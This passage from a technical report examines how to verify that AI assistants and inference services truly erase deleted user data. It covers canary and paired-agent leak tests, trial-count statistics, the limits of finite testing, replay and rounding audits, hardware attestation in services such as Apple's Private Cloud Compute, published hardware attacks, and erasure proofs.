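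The tester needs a new canary for each trial and must not include it in the question, since that would plant it again. An operator can also put a canary in a confidential system prompt and check whether it appears in a part of the service that should never receive that prompt.

A search for the exact canary will miss a paraphrase. When Ameur and colleagues ran their system with a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, it copied the exact secret into a later memory for 14 of 35 canaries and the topic, such as having a door code, for 22. A user who wants to hide a medical appointment may care about the topic as much as the date.

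Canary tests also fail to detect excessive deletion, because an assistant that has lost its whole memory will pass every one. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests for this by asking about facts the user wanted to keep. In one conversation, the user mentions working three twelve-hour shifts a week and asks the assistant to forget something else. If the system can describe the shifts in a control version of the conversation but not after the deletion, it has removed too much. The benchmark then gives the system a new fact of the same kind as the deleted one, to check that it can still learn.

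### Comparing two agents

AfterDeleteBench, introduced earlier as an example of comparing two worlds, is a more complete test of this kind. It compares an agent that received a since-deleted secret with a control that never did. Saleh and colleagues gave both the same model, background facts and questions. If *R* is 1 when the tester recovers the exact secret and 0 otherwise, the effect of the exposure over *N* pairs is:

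Δ = (1/*N*) × Σ (*R*ᵢ for the exposed agent − *R*ᵢ for the control)

The control matters because a model might guess a secret or infer it from the background facts. The two-thirds rate reported earlier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from *N* = 200 pairs. A single question of the form "What is my …?" recovered 136 secrets from the exposed agents and none from the controls, so Δ was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.615 to 0.745. On a second set of 200 pairs with unfamiliar names and wording, Δ was 0.64, and the controls again revealed no secrets.

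The researchers traced the leak to the summaries. An agent revealed none of the deleted secrets if it stored only individual messages, or if the system removed or rebuilt the affected summaries. The summaries in this test were word-for-word copies, so the two-thirds rate is not an estimate of how often commercial assistants leak.

In the experiment where 62% to 99% of the secrets were rebuilt from separate records, each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number. When the researchers removed the number as well, nobody could recover a complete secret, but the models still revealed the region in 66% to 100% of cases. A test that scored only complete secrets would have missed this leak and counted every deletion as successful.

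The results also depended on the testing method. In the main experiment, 50 of the secrets in each set were split across records, and eight questioning strategies recovered none of them. The later experiment recovered most of them by making sure that every part and the joining rule were available to the model. A tester who ran only the main experiment might have wrongly concluded that split secrets were safe.

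The scoring problem mentioned earlier hid even more leaks. The instructions told the models to put the answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program looked for it at the top level. The program recorded no leaks for Mistral and Phi-3, although their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. Once the instructions matched the program, it counted 75 and 78 recoveries.

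Testing can also put a secret back, because an agent that saves the test conversation stores its own answer as a new memory. Qwen repeated 64 of the 76 secrets it had revealed in a new session when the researchers prevented it from saving the answer, and all 76 when they allowed it. The other two models showed little or no consistent effect. Testers can avoid the problem by testing a copy of the agent or turning off memory during the test.

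Across all the questioning strategies in the main experiment, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question. For leaks this direct, testing more secrets is a better use of time than asking more questions about each one. Indirect leaks are harder to find by asking. Zhang and colleagues could work out far more secrets from the surviving records than the assistants recovered.

### How many trials are enough?

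Suppose a reset fails to remove a canary with probability *p*, and the test always detects a failure. The chance of seeing at least one leak in *n* independent trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For this to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). With *p* = 1%, that is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials.

| True leak rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a leak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
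| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The same formula gives an upper bound when a test finds nothing. After *n* trials without a leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 300 clean results would be less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

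Saleh and colleagues report a bound of 7.1% for zero recoveries in 50 trials, while this formula gives 5.8%. Their bound is higher because they use a two-sided interval, which puts only 2.5% of the error on each side.

The trials must be independent. Resetting an assistant once and asking it 300 questions counts as one trial of the reset. If a tester resets it ten times, asks 30 questions after each reset, and finds no failures, the upper bound on how often the reset fails is about 26%. Asking more questions after each reset helps only by making the tester more likely to notice a failure.

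Detecting a leak that changes an existing tendency takes far more trials than detecting a canary, because a clean system would almost never produce the canary. In the earlier example, an old chat raises the chance of recommending a certain hotel from 50% to 51%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 39,000 runs with the old chat and as many without it.

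All these figures also depend on how the tester chooses the questions. Random questions would usually miss the planted note about Lyon hotels described earlier, so a tester who suspects such a note should ask about Lyon directly.

### Why no finite test is complete

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite series of tests can show how a machine with an unknown number of internal states will behave in every case. For any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, another machine would give the same results in all of those experiments but behave differently in some other one.

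The proof constructs a service that passes every test the tester ran but still retains a secret from before the reset. Suppose the tester's longest experiment sends 1,000 requests after a reset. One can design a service that counts requests, behaves correctly for the first 1,000, and reveals the old secret on request 1,001. If the tester extends the experiment to 2,000 requests, a service with more states can count to 2,000 and reveal the secret on request 2,001.

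Knowing the maximum number of states would help in principle. Moore also showed that if two states of a machine with *n* states ever lead to different behaviour, some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. A reset has therefore worked for two different histories if no sequence of that length can distinguish the states they leave after the reset.

The tester still has to find the right sequence. A lock needs only a handful of states to check a six-digit code, but someone guessing the code may need a million attempts. Language models accept far more inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 300 billion years.

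The limit on the number of states doesn't help either, because a one-kilobyte memory note can take 2⁸¹⁹² different values, and each could be a different state of the service. Moore's result also assumes that the same inputs always give the same output, but a model's answers are partly random, so a tester might use the right trigger and still see a harmless reply.

Long delays are as hard to rule out as rare triggers. If a delayed write or a restored backup brings a secret back on day 30, a test that ends after 29 days cannot find it.

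Some failures would go undetected however long an outside test ran. If a copy of the traveller's chat were on a disk that no part of the service reads, it would not affect the service's answers or delays, so only someone with access to the disk could find it.

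## What can evidence from inside the system show?

An operator can collect evidence that a customer cannot get by sending requests. The operator can log every input used to produce an answer, recompute the answer, have the hardware sign a statement identifying the program it is running, and overwrite a memory chip. Each of these establishes something narrower than the claim that the old chat is gone.

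### Replaying an answer

Replay means computing an answer again from its declared inputs. The operator logs the weights *θ*, the full prompt *x* and the random seed *r*, and an auditor evaluates *f*(*θ*, *x*, *r*) on a trusted copy of the model. If the live answer differs from the replayed one by more than rounding can explain, something undeclared affected it. This kind of replay only checks an answer, whereas the selective replay described earlier rebuilds an agent's state.

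Suppose a user asks which city to visit for a weekend break, and the logged prompt contains only that question. On the trusted copy, the probability of "Paris" is 0.02. In the live service, the software added a note from a deleted chat without logging it, which raised the probability to 0.9, and the service answered "Paris".

One such answer proves little from its probability alone, because a clean system would also choose Paris once in 50 times. Three in a row are strong evidence, because a clean system would produce them with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million, while the system with the note would produce them 73% of the time.

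The seed makes the test much sharper. Many inference servers pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

token = the *i* with the largest *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ(*r*)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature (which sets the amount of randomness), and *g*ᵢ(*r*) is noise determined by the seed. An auditor with the same seed gets the same noise, so only a difference in the scores can change which token is chosen.

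If *T* is 1 and the note affects only the score for "Paris", it must add about 6.1 to that score to raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.9. The replay picks Paris on 2% of requests and the live service on 90%. Whenever the replay picks Paris, the live service does too, so they disagree on 88% of requests, and a single request would usually reveal the note.

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the auditor already has the text and can process it in one prefill. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking takes about 1% of the computation needed to generate the answer. The saving is smaller if prefill handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding, as *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) states. A check would then take between a fifth and a third as much computation as the original answer. An operator can reduce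 the total by checking only a random sample of answers.

A successful replay shows only that nothing undeclared shaped the answer. If the operator had logged the note as part of the prompt, the trusted copy would also have given Paris a probability of 0.9, and the replay would have matched. Someone must still check that the declared inputs contain no history. History is easy to spot if the prompt includes the words "prefers Paris", but harder to spot in a long summary or an encrypted block of earlier reasoning. The replay would also match if the weights had been trained on the deleted chat, since the trusted copy uses the same weights.

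Replay also requires a record of the prompt, which is one more copy of the user's data. An operator that has promised to keep nothing could replay each sampled answer immediately and then delete the record, or replay only requests from test accounts.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing a replay with the original run is complicated because the same inputs often give different answers, even when the server always takes the highest-scoring token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to rounding and to the number of requests a server processes together.

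Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server groups requests from several customers into a batch, and its GPU kernels (programs for operations such as multiplying matrices) use an order of addition suited to the batch size. A request can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy server than on a quiet one. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the answer continues from different text.

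Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of these kernels and 42 with an improved one.

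Making output reproducible still slowed many systems considerably in 2026. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the requests needed a reproducible answer, all 11 had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to 415. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for one decoding step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. But *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency with its own kernels, which suggests that much of the slowdown comes from kernels that engineers have not yet optimised.

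Both slower measurements came with a proposed remedy. Gond and colleagues generate tokens the fast way, recompute them in groups of a fixed size, and discard any that differ, so only requests that need reproducible answers cause extra work. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every decoding batch to the same size. This works because most ordinary kernels give consistent results when the batch size never changes. With this method, their decoding step took 32.6 milliseconds.

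### When a cached prefix changes the last digits

Rounding also qualifies the earlier claim that a correct prefix cache leaves answers unchanged. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores a server computed from an empty cache with its scores after reusing a cached prefix. With Llama 3.1 8B and vLLM's default settings, only 3 of 14 pairs matched exactly. An earlier request can therefore slightly change a later one's scores, even though the model uses the right text and weights.

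vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched all 14 pairs for Llama. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, it matched 11 or 13, depending on which attention software it used. SGLang's equivalent mode matched 9 or 10. Qin and colleagues point out that such mismatches need not be bugs, but they do mean that an auditor can't treat every difference as proof of hidden input.

Their own inference server, Vosti, matched all 5,488 pairs across seven models, in tests that also varied the batch and how the server divided the prompt. Vosti comes with a machine-checked proof that every reusable cache entry equals the value the server would compute from scratch. Before reusing an entry, it compares the tokens themselves as well as their hashes, so a hash collision can't cause a false match.

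On such a server, a single different bit would be evidence of an undeclared input or a fault. But the guarantee covers only one GPU with a fixed configuration, assumes the compiler and hardware work correctly, and doesn't cover timing. It also starts from the finished prompt, so the proof doesn't cover a memory that the application added to the prompt. Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode at generating text, but slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

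### Telling a fault from rounding

Most services will not be exactly reproducible, so an auditor needs a test that tolerates rounding. Karvonen and colleagues published one in November 2025, called Token-DiFR. The auditor uses the provider's seed and computes, for each position, how far the provider's token falls below the auditor's own choice:

gap = (*ℓ*ⱼ + *T* × *g*ⱼ) − (*ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ)

Token *i* is the one the provider returned, and *j* is the one the auditor would have picked. If they match, the gap is zero. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched, and rounding usually caused only small gaps in the rest. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from servers known to be correct.

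| Fault | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights stored with 4 bits per number | Within 300 |
| Wrong random seed | About 100 to 500 |
| KV cache stored with 8 bits per number | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand if the auditor uses the same hardware; unreliable for one model if not |

For the 4-bit weights, the AUC for separating faulty from honest servers was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also detected a simulated bug that made the server choose badly for 1% of tokens.

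None of these tests involved leftover memory, so the detection figures don't apply to it. The faults in the table affect the whole answer, while a memory may change a single word. In the Paris example, the gap at that word is at most 6.1, which adds only about 0.02 to an average over 300 tokens. The later words would not help much either, because the auditor scores them as continuations of the live answer. That answer already contains "Paris", so the trusted copy would also go on to recommend the Louvre. An auditor looking for hidden memories should therefore examine the largest individual gaps. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped with rare bugs.

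Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic could run it on their own traffic, but a customer could use it only for open models. For closed models, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider prove its computation cryptographically for a random sample of requests, without revealing the weights. Sampling keeps the throughput loss to about 1%.

That method is meant to catch providers who use a cheaper model to save money or who overstate token counts, and it assumes they cheat on at least 10% of requests. In the paper's example, where each check catches only 1% of bad answers, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detection. If a surviving memory affected one request in a million, the same chance of detection would take about 300 million checks. The auditor's test requests also wouldn't come from the traveller's account, so they might never involve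 her memories.

### Changing an input that should have no effect

An operator can also look for hidden inputs by deliberately changing one. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) did this for routers, programs that try a small model first and call a larger one only if necessary. A router should not have access to the correct answer to a test question, or to the larger model's reply, before calling that model. If it reads either without logging the access, the log will contain no sign of the problem.

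The test runs the router twice with the same visible information *s* and the same random draws *ξ*, but different hidden data *H* and *H*′. An honest router takes the same action both times:

*π*(*s*, *H*, *ξ*) = *π*(*s*, *H*′, *ξ*)

This is noninterference applied to a single decision. If the action changes, the router must have used the hidden data.

Hu and colleagues planted faults in the routers and compared two audits. The first checked only the log and caught 99.83% of the faults that left a trace there, but none of the unlogged reads. The second added the paired runs and caught 99.82% of the unlogged reads, with no false alarms. Some faults appeared only when two hidden fields changed together. Changing both fields detected 99.29% of these, while changing one at a time detected none.

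Overlooking such faults can change a study's result. Correcting the records changed the conclusion about which router was better for its cost in 784 of 2,304 corrupted comparisons.

The high detection rates were measured on faults the researchers had planted, in fields they already knew to vary. The method also relies on the program that records the events to be accurate, and it has not been applied to an assistant's memory. An operator could adapt it by copying the travel app's whole system, replacing the traveller's old data in one copy, and sending both copies the same request with the same seed. A difference in the answers beyond rounding would prove that the old data still reaches the model. Matching answers would not rule out old data remaining in a cache or log that the operator forgot to replace.

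### Proving which program is running

All these tests rely on someone inside the company to run them honestly. Attestation replaces part of that trust with a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software it is running. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software. A chip signs this hash together with a fresh random number from the client, so the operator can't pass off an old statement as new. The client checks the hash against a list of approved programs before it sends any data. The hardware also encrypts memory to stop the machine's owner from reading it. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for this protection on H100 GPUs.

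Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, was the first large service to use attestation for private AI requests. Apple announced it in June 2024 with five requirements. The one closest to a clean slate is "stateless computation", which Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* defines as using personal data only to answer the request and not retaining it afterwards, "including via logging or for debugging".

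The other requirements are meant to make that promise hard to break:

- Technical limits enforce the guarantees. AI Engineer, in an account of a 2025 conference talk, describes this as removing forbidden abilities from the server instead of banning their use.
- Staff have no privileged access to running servers. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple as having left out remote shells and interactive debugging tools.
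- An attacker can't easily direct an attack at one chosen user.
- Outsiders can inspect the software. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), the company publishes the software image of every production version, and users' devices refuse to send data to servers running anything else.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute beyond its own hardware. A new version of Siri uses a custom Gemini model and Nvidia GPUs, and Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the data is never stored (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). The servers run in Google Cloud, with Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the five requirements are unchanged, but users now depend on more companies' hardware.

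Meta and Google have built similar systems. Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025 to summarise WhatsApp messages on attested AMD and Nvidia hardware. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for Pixel phone features. Both companies promise not to keep the data after answering.

The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's system before its launch. It found a timing leak, which Google considered low risk, in the component that hides users' network addresses. NCC Group concluded that the design greatly limits what outsiders could obtain, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data. This should reassure users who worry about a dishonest employee, but users still have to trust Google itself.

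### A known program can still remember

Attestation identifies a program but does not establish that the program erases user data. Suppose the travel app runs on attested hardware and loads the traveller's memory file at the start of each session. The attested hash covers the program but not the file, so it stays the same when she deletes a chat, and also if the operator restores last week's copy of the file.

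Attesting a vLLM server has the same limitation. The signature could confirm that the server includes the reset command, which never checks whether the reset worked, but it could not confirm that the cache is empty.

Someone therefore has to read the program to find every place where it can write data. Apple's published images make this possible. Apple's servers also create new disk encryption keys at each restart and never save the old ones, so whatever a program wrote to the disk becomes unreadable. Between restarts, the promise still depends on the software.

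The promise of stateless computation also depends on what the operator does with the data. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) accepts that the promise could hold if Apple only runs models. If Apple also trained on user requests, the weights would retain information from them, and the promise would probably not hold.

### Attacks on the hardware

Two papers showed that someone with physical access could defeat this kind of hardware cheaply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) placed a small circuit board between a processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic, using equipment they built for under $1,000. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same code, so they could recover secrets from repeated patterns, including keys that sign attestations. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used a $50 board to attack Intel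 and AMD processors paired with an older type of memory.

An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge a valid attestation for an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues also used this to undermine Nvidia's protected GPUs, because the GPUs' security depends partly on the processor they are attached to. The client would see a correct signature and an approved hash while the operator's software copied every prompt.

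Intel and AMD do not claim that their products protect against physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but a data centre's operator has physical access to every machine in it. Apple's new system uses Intel's TDX, one of the technologies that *TEE.fail* broke, so Apple's promise now relies partly on physical security in Google's data centres.

### Proving that memory is empty

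*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes another method, designed for small devices, that tests the memory itself and needs no signing key. The auditor sends enough fresh random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device must then prove that it holds all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has no room left for anything it stored before.

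If the device secretly keeps *s* bits of old data, it has to drop at least *s* bits of the new data and guess them later. Its chance of returning everything correctly is at most:

P(success) ≤ 2^(−*s*)

To keep even a 1,000-byte message, the device would have to guess 8,000 bits of the random data. Instead of asking for all the data back, the auditor can send a random key at the end and ask for a short code that depends on both the key and all the data. The random data must come from the auditor, because a device that generated it from a short seed could store the seed, keep the old data, and recreate the random data on demand.

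Checking only a few blocks would be faster but would protect privacy much less. If a GPU with 80 GB of memory kept 1% of its old contents, testing 300 random blocks would detect some of them 95% of the time. If it kept only one 1,000-byte block, the same test would find it about once in 270,000 runs.

The proof assumes that the auditor knows how much memory the device has and that the device can't get outside help. A sensor with one memory chip may meet these conditions. A GPU in a data centre is connected to ordinary memory, disks and other machines, any of which could hold the old data or the random data during the test. The auditor would have to disconnect the GPU from these or fill them all at once. The method could then confirm that the GPU's cache is empty, but it couldn't rule out that someone copied the cache beforehand.

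### Destroying keys

Destroying a disk's encryption key, called cryptographic erasure, is usually more practical than overwriting the data. Solid-state drives move data between blocks and keep spare ones, so an ordinary overwrite can miss old copies. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in September 2025, accepts cryptographic erasure only if the system encrypted the data before writing it to the disk, the encryption is strong enough, and the operator destroys every copy of the key, including backups.

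An auditor can check the first two conditions from the system's design and settings. The third is harder to check because no record can prove that nobody made another copy of the key. A log from the device that held the key can show when the device destroyed it, and the auditor can search the known backups for other copies. As with the summaries described earlier, any copy of the data that was not encrypted with that key stays readable.

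The table summarises what each method can find in the main carriers, and what it can miss.

| Method | Memories and summaries | Prefix caches | Weights | Logs, disks and backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Finds undeclared items that changed an answer; misses declared or unused ones | Finds wrong vectors if their effect exceeds rounding | Finds the wrong checkpoint; misses what the right one learned | Misses copies that no answer used |
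| Changing hidden inputs | Finds effects of the items the tester changes; misses all others | Works only if the tester can change the cache separately | Needs a second model trained without the data | Misses copies that no answer used |
| Attestation | Identifies the program that reads them; misses what they contain | Identifies the cache software; misses old entries | Can confirm which weights are loaded; misses what they learned | Misses copies outside the attested machine |
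| Proof of erasure | Covers only the memory it fills | Covers a GPU's cache; misses external stores | Removes the copy on that device; misses other copies | Misses every disk outside the test |
| Cryptographic erasure | Covers items under the destroyed key; misses unencrypted text and items under other keys | Covers encrypted stores; misses vectors in use on a GPU | Misses what training has already added | Covers encrypted backups; fails if a copy of the key survives |
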